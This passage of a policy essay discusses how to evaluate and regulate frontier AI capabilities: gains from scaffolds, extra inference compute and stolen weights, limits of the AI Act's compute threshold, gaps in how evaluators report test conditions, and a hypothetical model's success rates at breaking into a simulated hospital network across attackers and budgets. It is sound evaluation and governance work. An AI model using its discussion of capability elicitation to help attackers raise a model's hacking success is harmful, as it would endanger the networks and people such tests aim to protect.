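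| Inference gain | More computing per task | A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini |
| Systems gain | Scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use | Google's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government might add its own list of undisclosed software flaws |

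They expect three more to become important. Models may control robots, keep learning after release, or interact in such large numbers that they cause effects no single model would, such as a chain of failures in financial markets.

A limit based on training compute doesn't reflect gains made after training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That number is fixed when training ends, so a user who gives the model a better scaffold or twenty times as many tokens can raise its success rate a great deal without changing its legal status.

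Rules based on tests before release work better, but only for the gains the developer thought to test. Scaffolds cost little compared with training, and others can freely copy a published one. More computing can also narrow the gap between a restricted model and one anybody can download. Goemans, Altman and colleagues report that the downloadable DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In that case, a threshold that restricts only the stronger model may give little protection.

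Their first proposal is that developers ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for a model's absolute limit. This is close to Redwood Research's view of evaluators as substitutes for attackers, with the useful addition of a timespan. A test of what a small team could do in a week soon after release doesn't cover what the same team could do in a year, after others have published better scaffolds.

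They also want evaluation to continue after release. Developers could watch leaderboards and public code for new methods and retest when one works. The researchers consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because regular relationships between computing and performance have begun to emerge. Forecasts of single runs have done poorly so far, but trends over many tasks may be easier to predict.

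Other proposals place duties on someone besides the developer. A company that builds a much more capable hacking agent on top of another firm's model is best placed to test the combination. Cloud providers might notice a customer who uses an unusual amount of computing on work that a classifier has flagged as dangerous. Goemans, Altman and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many builders to check them all, that monitoring customers may break privacy law, and that dangerous use may not take enough computing to stand out.

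The main objection is that the base model limits what any scaffold can do, so regulators should concentrate on the model. Evidence from coding agents partly supports this, since the model usually mattered much more than the scaffold. But AISI made one model's time horizon about six times as long by raising the token budget alone. Goemans, Altman and colleagues reply that non-model gains increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous result, even if the strongest models determine what is possible. That is a good reason to keep rules for models and add others. When deciding how many of a developer's duties to move elsewhere, regulators should consider that nine of the eleven co-authors work for a developer that would benefit from sharing its duties.

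### What evaluators disclose

Rules that refer to conditions are useful only if evaluators report those conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. An automated search found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 qualified. For 12,668 of these, they could use Epoch AI's capability index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best one publicly available at the time.

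The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. A paper that tests an older or cheaper model can still be sound, but just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small model without tools.

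The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be better than average in other ways too, but the difference is large enough to treat the 10.45 figure with caution.

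The findings about missing conditions don't depend on those estimates. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that journals and funders could enforce. They did not rerun the studies, so the audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation.

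In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often reported that their newest models did well on biology and hacking tests, then declared them safe enough without explaining why those results implied safety. He also thought that the companies elicited too little capability from their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

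The frameworks have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk at the level it considered acceptable. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A threshold of 20% on a hacking test is of little use unless someone explains why 19% is safe and what the score would be with next year's scaffolds.

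### One finding in five forms

Suppose evaluators test an imaginary model, Alder, on breaking into a simulated hospital network. They estimate each attacker's chance of getting in at least once for a given total spending on computing.

| Attacker | Spends $10 | Spends $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with the public chatbot | under 1% | 2% |
| Programmer with a paid account and a public scaffold | 2% | 15% |
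| Criminal group with stolen weights and its own scaffold | 10% | 45% |

The evaluators use total spending because Alder's attempts are not independent. If they were, the programmer's 2% chance with $10 would become 87% with $1,000, instead of 15%.

The evaluators could report this finding in any of five forms.

| Form | What it would contain | A decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
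| Single threshold | Alder has crossed the 20% limit | Whether to apply extra safeguards | Who crossed it, and at what cost |
| Curve | The criminal group succeeds 10% of the time with $10, 28% with $100 and 45% with $1,000 | How much margin to leave for cheaper computing | Other attackers |
| Ability profile | Alder is at level 4 for technical knowledge and level 3 for attention; the task needs level 4 for both | Which other tasks to test | Tools, money and people |
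| Operating domain | Only verified security firms may use Alder, on their clients' networks, with $10 of computing per client | What the company may sell and an inspector should check | What happens if the weights leak |
| Actors against resources | The whole table above | Which safeguard to pay for first | Attackers and budgets that nobody included |

The table shows that only the criminal group exceeded 20%, so the developer should protect the weights from theft before making the chatbot's filters stricter. With only the threshold, the developer would have known that it had to do something, but it might have spent its money on the filters.

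The curve helps predict the effect of cheaper computing. The criminal group reaches 20% with about $40 of computing, so if prices fall to a tenth, the same result will cost about $4, and the $10 column will contain roughly what $100 buys now. But the curve can't help the company set a spending limit for customers, because thieves running the model on their own machines would ignore the limit. To set one, the evaluators would need a curve for the programmer.

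A profile is most useful when the task changes. Alder's profile suggests that it fails because it loses track of details, so a simpler network that needs only level 3 for attention would be more vulnerable than the simulated one. The profile also shows which improvement to watch for in the next model. The prediction could fail if a scaffold made up for Alder's poor attention by keeping notes.

Of the five forms, only an operating domain directly states what people may do. An inspector can check a customer's identity and spending much more easily than measure a capability. But the company needs some of the other forms to justify the domain. A limit of $10 per client is sensible only because someone has measured what $10 and $1,000 buy.

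The table is probably the best record to keep for a model that could be misused, because evaluators can derive the threshold and much of the domain from it. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model might reasonably prefer a domain and a profile.

### Objections to detailed maps

Detailed maps cost more than single scores, and the added cost varies by row. At the average cost in AISI's March study, a full set of cyber tests for each of the six entries in Alder's table would cost about $22,000, a small sum for a large developer. The row for novices is more expensive because a realistic entry needs human participants, and Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Evaluators could run human trials less often than the other tests, as in Righetti's timetable.

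Maps can also become outdated within months, as new scaffolds and cheaper computing make their entries too low. A single score becomes outdated just as fast, and readers can't tell from it which condition has changed. Evaluators can date each entry and decide in advance what would trigger a new test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a roughly fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. California similarly requires a new application for a new type of road.

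A map could also help attackers. They would learn little from a curve except that more computing helps, which they probably know. A table listing the successful scaffold and prompts is closer to a set of instructions. Developers can publish broad categories, such as "a public scaffold", and give regulators the details. The public then has to trust people it can't check, so it becomes more important to have outside evaluators with full access and the freedom to publish their disagreements.

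A regulator can set a clear trigger within a table. This addresses the last objection, that officials in a hurry need one clear trigger and that a table gives a company six numbers to argue about. The regulator could require stronger safeguards as soon as any entry reaches 20%, or set a lower limit for novices because there are so many of them. Above all, it should choose the rows and limits before the results arrive.

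No such list will be complete, so a regulator also needs a way to act on conditions that nobody wrote down. California's permits set out roads, speeds and weather in detail, but the DMV can respond to an imminent hazard even if it isn't on the list.
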